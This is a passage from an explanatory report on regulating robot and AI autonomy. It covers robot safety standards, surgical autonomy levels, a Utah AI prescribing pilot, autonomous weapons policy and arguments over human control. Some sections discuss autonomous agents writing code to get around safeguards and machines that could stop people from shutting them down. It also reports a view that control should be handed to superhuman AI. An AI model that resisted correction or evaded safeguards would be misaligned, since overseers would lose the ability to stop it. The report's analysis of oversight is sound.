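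The new version also changes what counts as "collaborative", the industry's term for robots that work close to people. According to IDEC, which makes automation equipment, a company can now get approval only for a collaborative application, which includes the tool, the object and the task. This is sensible because an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife.

These requirements don't depend on how well the robot does its job. A robot that places 96% of brackets correctly and one that places 99.99% correctly need the same emergency stop. The standard is also written for workplaces. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 doesn't apply where the public has access.

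Humanoids don't yet have their own safety standard. ISO is developing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, and by mid-2026 it was a committee draft. Novanta, which is helping to write it, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. One guide reviewed five planned ISO safety texts for humanoid and legged robots, and Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that none had been published. The draft of ISO 25785-1 excludes homes and workplaces open to the public, so even the finished version won't cover a humanoid that helps an older person get dressed. ISO 13482, an older standard for personal care robots, covers some uses outside industry.

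China is planning broader rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write those standards by 2028, including a method for grading humanoids' abilities. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for a mandatory standard on ethical design. Humanoids would have to keep reminding people that they are robots and get a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. Manufacturers would also have to prevent them from encouraging emotional dependence. The ministry is also consulting on eight other mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. These are proposals to write standards, so nobody has to comply with them yet.

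Research has not filled the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer covered standards, cybersecurity or social effects.

### Levels for surgical robots

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots:

| Level | What the robot does |
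|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Guides or steadies the surgeon's movements |
| 2 | Carries out a task the surgeon specifies, such as a row of stitches |
| 3 | Proposes ways to do a task, then carries out the one the surgeon selects or approves |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions while a surgeon supervises |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation without a surgeon |

Most robots on the market are near the bottom of this range. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scale to classify 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 86% at level 1, 6% at level 3, and none higher.

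Research robots have gone further. *SRT-H* (2025), by Ji Woong Kim and colleagues, describes a robot that learned part of a gallbladder removal from human demonstrations. One network chooses the next step and gives instructions or corrections in words, and another turns them into movements. The robot placed clips and made cuts on eight pig gallbladders without human help, and succeeded every time. But eight successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31% (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The gallbladders were also outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or heavy bleeding. An earlier robot, STAR, sewed together the intestines of living pigs in 2022, with people supervising.

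These levels have no legal force. The FDA clears a robot for a stated medical use, often because it is similar enough to a device already on sale. This works well for small changes, but a series of them could add up to a much more autonomous robot without anyone deciding to allow it. If the FDA recorded each robot's level, it could require new clinical evidence when a robot moved to a higher level.

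A manufacturer can submit a plan to the FDA that lists the software changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a robot's stitching policy as long as the new version damages tissue no more often than the old one in a fixed set of trials. Every update makes earlier test results less reliable, and the plan partly solves this problem by requiring new tests before each release. This works only if the tests are good and the company doesn't train the policy on the trials it uses to test it.

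### Loosening supervision by count

Yang and colleagues observed that a robot at the highest levels would in effect practise medicine, which US states regulate, while the FDA regulates devices. Utah has already had to deal with this question for software. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a state-approved pilot that began in October 2026. An AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, and supervision loosens in three stages:

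1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system starts at level 5, where the computer needs approval, and moves to about level 7, where it acts and then reports. The plan is easy to understand, and everyone knows in advance when supervision will change. But the numbers need justification. If physicians find no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate is probably below 3%. If they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6%. These limits seem reasonable if the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and an error means a week of irritated skin. They would be far too high for a blood thinner, where a wrong dose can kill.

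It would be better to base the count on the highest acceptable error rate. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000, for example, would take about 30,000 cases with no errors. The count also needs a pass mark. If physicians correct five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system has reached 100 patients but isn't ready.

The reviews would also miss some kinds of harm. A physician can see that a prescription doesn't match a patient's record, but not that the patient forgot to mention an allergy. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Physicians may also start to approve prescriptions without much thought after the first few dozen correct ones, as the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment did with wrong diagnoses. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the pilot, for physicians to catch before any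 reach a patient, could test for this.

The usefulness of the weekly sample depends on its size. Suppose a software update raises the error rate to 2% and a physician checks 20 cases a week. The physician has a 67% chance of finding no errors in the first week and a 20% chance of finding none in the first four weeks. Returning to full review after every major update would be safer, but it would slow the company down.

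A similar scheme could work for robots. The owner of the bowl robot might approve its first 100 handovers, then review recordings of the next 400. A physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it and can often correct one soon afterwards, but an owner reviewing a recording can't undo an injury. A robot that could hurt someone would therefore need many more approvals before its owner switched to reviewing recordings.

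### Autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually.

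The directive's firmest requirement is that senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They consider whether it has passed realistic tests, including against an enemy that adapts, and whether it can avoid attacking unintended targets. Weapons that automatically defend crewed ships and bases against attack are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they don't select people as targets. One example is a ship's Phalanx gun, which can shoot down incoming missiles when there may be too little time for a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

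A weapon may need a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. This matters for weapons that learn, since retraining can change which objects they treat as targets. However, the officials who decide work for the organisation that wants to use the weapon, and a future administration could change the directive without a new law.

No international treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus,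 so a single country can block the result. For now, countries must follow the general laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish between soldiers and civilians but don't specify how much autonomy a weapon may have.

### What happens when the machine improves

These rules differ most in how they treat a machine that gets better at its job:

| Rule | What it limits | Evidence | When the machine improves |
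|---|---|---|---|
| California robotaxi permit | Places, conditions and number of cars | Test miles and a safety case | The company can apply for a wider domain |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Task, movement space and ways of stopping | The manufacturer's risk assessment, sometimes with an outside check | The manufacturer can make changes it planned for; an unplanned change that adds risk may need a new assessment |
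| ISO 10218 | Speed, force and ways of stopping | Tests of the safety functions | The limits stay the same |
| FDA clearance | Medical use | Similarity to an existing device, or new clinical data | The company applies again or follows an authorised plan |
| Utah pilot | Choice of treatments and amount of review | Number of patients | Review loosens after 100 and 500 patients |
| Directive 3000.09 | Development and fielding of weapons | Realistic tests and senior review | Officials review substantial changes |

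Limits on speed, force and space are especially useful for robots that learn, because they don't depend on an estimate of the robot's success rate. A fleet could receive a new policy every few minutes and still never exceed 250 millimetres per second, as long as a separate controller enforces the limit. But these limits prevent only physical harm from the robot's movements, so a robot that stays within them can still hand someone the wrong medicine.

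Permits and clearances can cover such mistakes, but they rely on evidence about one version of the machine. Authorities can require new tests after each update, as an FDA plan does, or accept that the evidence will become outdated over time. California's test miles are more useful for deciding whether to let a company start than for checking a fleet whose software changes every month. To check the fleet, the DMV needs the reports that companies and police send it after the company starts.

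The Utah pilot is the only one of the six that loosens supervision at a fixed count. In the others, a company or official has to make a new decision to give the machine more autonomy. Reducing autonomy usually takes a decision too, which is a weakness because the decision can be slow. The DMV took three weeks to suspend Cruise's permits after the accident. Automatic demotion, as in the *ARC* proposal, is meant to avoid that delay.

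Household robots don't need a permit like a robotaxi's, and neither ISO 10218 nor the draft standard for balancing robots covers homes. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that come under certain EU laws on electrical and radio equipment, and a manufacturer might argue that its robot qualifies. General product safety laws would still apply, but they don't specify when a robot must ask for help or who must watch it. So in most homes the owner will decide whether the robot may, for example, carry a glass bowl past a toddler, and will probably have less training than the operator in Tempe had.

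## Should some decisions never be left to a machine?

An owner deciding whether to let a robot carry a glass bowl past a toddler would want to know how often it drops things. But some philosophers, engineers and companies argue that people should keep control of certain decisions however rarely the machine fails. They disagree about which decisions these are and why.

### A fixed ceiling

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, even as machines improve. They put software agents on a five-step scale according to what the AI model controls. On the first step, the model only produces output, and code that people wrote determines what happens next. On the second, it chooses between paths that developers laid out. On the third, it chooses which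 tools to use and how, and on the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. On the fifth, the only one they call fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency and safety, and asked how each would be affected as people gave up more control. They thought efficiency could improve or get worse, but expected the risks to safety, privacy and security to grow. On the first four steps toward full autonomy, developers control what code an agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions in advance. A fully autonomous agent, which writes its own code, could get around a safeguard in a way its developers never considered. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against this risk.

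They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the mistake.

This ceiling would affect few of today's robots. The bowl robot's VLA chooses every movement but can't write software, so it would reach the fourth step at most, even in a house with no supervisor. A robot whose language model wrote a new program for each chore might reach the fifth. The ceiling protects people's ability to correct a machine, but it doesn't reserve specific decisions for them, such as whether to give someone medicine.

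Mitchell and colleagues show that risks grow as people give up control, but people also cause accidents when they keep it, and anyone arguing for a limit on autonomy has to count those accidents too. The people who recognized the false alarm had time to compare warnings, but a driver has no time to approve the release of an airbag.

Their best reply is that losing control is worse than an ordinary accident. If people can still stop a machine that makes a mistake, they can repair or withdraw it. If it can override them, they may have to live with that mistake and all the later ones. The off-switch game supports a similar conclusion, that being able to stop a machine is valuable while it may be wrong about what people want. This is a good reason not to build a system that could prevent people from stopping it, but a much weaker reason to have someone watch a fixed arm that anyone nearby can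 unplug.

A limit on autonomy can also be temporary. The *ARC* proposal's ban on its highest level, for example, could end if better evidence appeared. Mitchell and colleagues, however, want people to keep some control even over a machine as capable as a person.

Microsoft took a similar position in September 2026, when it published a draft code of conduct for its AI models that ranks human control above capability and autonomy. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and that any violation of the code counts as a failure. Completing a task therefore wouldn't justify breaking a rule. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

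A ranking like this is clear when someone presses a stop button, but less clear when a person is about to cause an accident. The F-16 system that pulls a jet out of a dive is designed to take control from the pilot. Microsoft's code doesn't cover fighter jets, but a robot maker that adopted the same ranking would have to decide whether the ranking allows such a system. One could argue that people are still in control because they chose in advance to let the machine overrule a pilot in an emergency. But then designers need another rule for when an earlier choice outranks a later command. A written code also can't guarantee that a model will follow it, because that depends on training and testing.

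### Who answers for a machine that learns?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave a different reason for caution in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A machine's manufacturer or operator is usually held responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, they may be unable to do either. It then seems unfair to blame them for something they couldn't have foreseen, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

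Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument against autonomous weapons. If a weapon attacks the wrong target, the programmers may have warned that this would sometimes happen, the commander who sent it into battle didn't choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, so armies shouldn't use these weapons.

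Fleet learning could produce such a gap. Suppose a fleet of packing robots copies a dangerous arm swing from successful attempts, and one then hits someone. No engineer programmed the swing, and no operator demonstrated it.

But someone at the company chose to train the robots on outcomes alone, and could have foreseen that this might teach them dangerous movements. Most people would hold a dog's owner responsible for letting it run loose if it bit someone, even though the owner can't predict everything it will do. Under the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software, a manufacturer may also have to compensate people harmed by a defective product without proof that it was negligent.

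Compensation doesn't fully answer Sparrow, because a bereaved family may also want someone to explain, apologise or face punishment. This matters a great deal when a weapon kills the wrong person but hardly at all when a robot chips a bowl.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a machine can act by itself without leaving a gap. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The two philosophers set out a pair of conditions:

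- **Tracking:** the machine responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** people can trace the machine's actions back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person understands what the machine can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the robot directly, so a warehouse robot working alone at night could meet both. A supervisor who approves every movement without understanding the robot would not meet the tracing condition.

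The Uber car in Tempe failed the tracking condition. A woman walking across the road is a reason to slow down, but the software kept losing track of her movement. The chance to make her injuries less severe was also a reason to brake hard, but the software did not take it into account.

Tracing is harder to judge. The operator had trained for the job and knew she was supposed to take over, but the car gave her no sign that it was having trouble. Uber's engineers knew about the braking delay, and its managers knew about the missing safeguards. The best candidate for meeting this condition would be someone who approved the whole arrangement, knowing that the software relied on one poorly monitored person to brake. If nobody at Uber understood the whole arrangement, the car failed this condition as well.

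The tracking condition is difficult to apply because people must decide whose reasons count. Uber's braking delay protected passengers and the drivers behind from needless sudden stops, but in Tempe it left a pedestrian less protected. A robot could follow its owner's reasons perfectly and treat everyone else badly. Limiting the condition to relevant moral reasons helps, but people would have to agree on those reasons before they could test whether a robot responds to them.

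### Blame without control

Keeping a person formally in charge can also create a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can take the blame for an automated system's accident even though they had little control over what happened. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operators protect the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

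After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She shared the blame because she hadn't been watching the road, but Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly.

A law that requires a human supervisor could therefore make matters worse if companies comply only by naming someone on a form. Regulators could ask whether the supervisor had the time, information and authority to refuse. If not, the person who designed the arrangement should answer for it.

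### If the robot is safer alone

Requiring a supervisor is hardest to defend if the supervisor makes things worse. No one has yet shown this for a surgical robot, but suppose a network of hospitals performs 10,000 operations of one kind each year. Suppose also that 2% of patients have a serious complication when a robot operates alone, and 3% do when a surgeon supervises and can take over, because some takeovers come at bad moments and the surgeons are out of practice. Requiring a surgeon would then cause 100 extra serious complications a year.

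The hospitals would first have to check that the difference was real. A trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The hospitals would also have to assign patients at random. Otherwise, surgeons might choose to supervise the most difficult operations, which would make supervision look worse than it is.

Even if the result held up, a patient could object that other things matter besides complications. A singer with a thyroid tumour might prefer an operation that leaves some tissue behind to protect the nerve that controls the voice, even with a higher risk of the tumour returning. A robot might perform either operation well, but its complication rate doesn't show which one this patient should have. The patient may also want to discuss the choice with a person, and to have someone to question if the operation goes wrong.

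A surgeon could object to taking the blame for cuts a robot made. They could also point out that if surgeons stop operating, nobody will be able to finish an operation when a robot breaks down.

The hospital might worry about a fault that affects every robot at once. Suppose an update raises the complication rate from 2% to 20%. The network does about 192 operations a week, so the fault would cause about 35 extra complications a week and cancel out the year's benefit in just under three weeks. Staff who counted complications weekly should notice the fault sooner. This risk is a strong reason to introduce updates at a few hospitals first, but it does little to justify putting a surgeon beside every robot.

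These objections can all be met without a surgeon supervising every stitch. The patient needs a conversation before the operation, and the surgeon needs the hospital or manufacturer to accept responsibility for the robot's movements. The hospital needs some surgeons to keep operating by hand, which is a drawback if their patients have more complications than the robot's. Good results could therefore justify letting the robot operate alone, but not letting it choose the operation.

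Some patients might still insist on a human surgeon, and a hospital could reasonably allow this because the extra risk would fall mainly on them. A person who insists on driving, however, also puts others at risk. If driverless cars prove safer overall, as the injury data on robotaxis suggest, the case for limiting human driving could become stronger than the case for limiting human surgery.

### High automation with high human control

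The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea that people must give up control to gain automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats the two as separate dimensions:

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **High automation** | Airbag, pacemaker | Digital camera |
| **Low automation** | Clock, mousetrap | Piano, bicycle |

A digital camera can set the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer frames the picture, previews it and decides when to take it. Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for this combination of automation and human control, though he accepts that an airbag has to act without human input.

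Some forms of shared control fit this idea well. A virtual fixture automatically keeps a gripper away from a hot stove but leaves the user free to move it anywhere else. Blending the user's commands with the robot's doesn't fit, because giving the robot more control leaves the user with less.

Human control is also hard to maintain over large fleets, because attention is limited. If one remote assistant divided their time equally among 43 driverless taxis, each would get about 1.4 seconds a minute. The assistant can answer an occasional question, but can't control how each car drives.

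The claim therefore depends on what control means. A person can let a robot carry out every movement and still choose its goal, see its plan and stop it, but they can't make each decision within a fast movement. VLAs usually don't make a plan that a person could see. A world model like Yuan and colleagues' could serve as the camera's preview if its predictions were accurate and the person had time to look at them.

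### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued over similar questions about AI in general. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on a view that unnamed sources described as common inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. On this view, humanity should hand some decisions to AI systems that far surpass human intelligence. Supporters argue that if such a system could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare it to letting driverless cars replace human drivers once statistics show the cars are safer.

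Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future.

Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

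Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. He opposed the first and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

His view of the second was mixed. His examples, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought more automation was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives, but accepted that companies might have to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, or to limit how far AI develops more powerful AI by itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*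 (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with him against the slogans. The companies may disagree less than the quotations suggest. Castro notes that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's, and the companies are all building products that do more without human input.

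Amodei's distinction works well for the bowl robot, which completes a task without governing anyone. It is less clear for software that ranks patients on a surgical waiting list. Ranking them is a well-defined task, but it also determines who stays in pain longer. A better test might be whether a decision settles a conflict between people's interests. If it does, people need a way to set the rules and challenge the result, even if the software applies the rules more consistently than a person would.

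### Facts and values

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements but not others:

| Question | Mainly about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do patients do better when the robot operates alone? | Facts | A randomised trial |
| Can the supervisor refuse in time? | Facts | Staging failures without warning |
| Could the machine prevent people from stopping it? | Facts | Tests, though a future version might behave differently |
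| How many extra injuries are worth accepting to keep a person in charge? | Values | A decision by the people at risk or their representatives |
| Whose reasons should a robot follow when they conflict? | Values | Laws and public debate |
| Does it matter if nobody is to blame for a death? | Values | Possibly nothing |

One way to tell practical objections from objections of principle is to ask whether better data would change the person's mind. Someone who opposes driverless cars only because they crash should accept them once they crash less than human drivers. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents", a belief that crash statistics could not refute.

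Many arguments combine factual claims with claims about values. Mitchell and colleagues argue that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit, which is a factual claim, and that people should always keep some control, which is a claim about values. For now, both claims support the same limit on autonomy. If someone showed that a fully autonomous agent could save many lives, the factual claim would fail, and defenders of the limit would have to explain why people should keep control even if more people died as a result.
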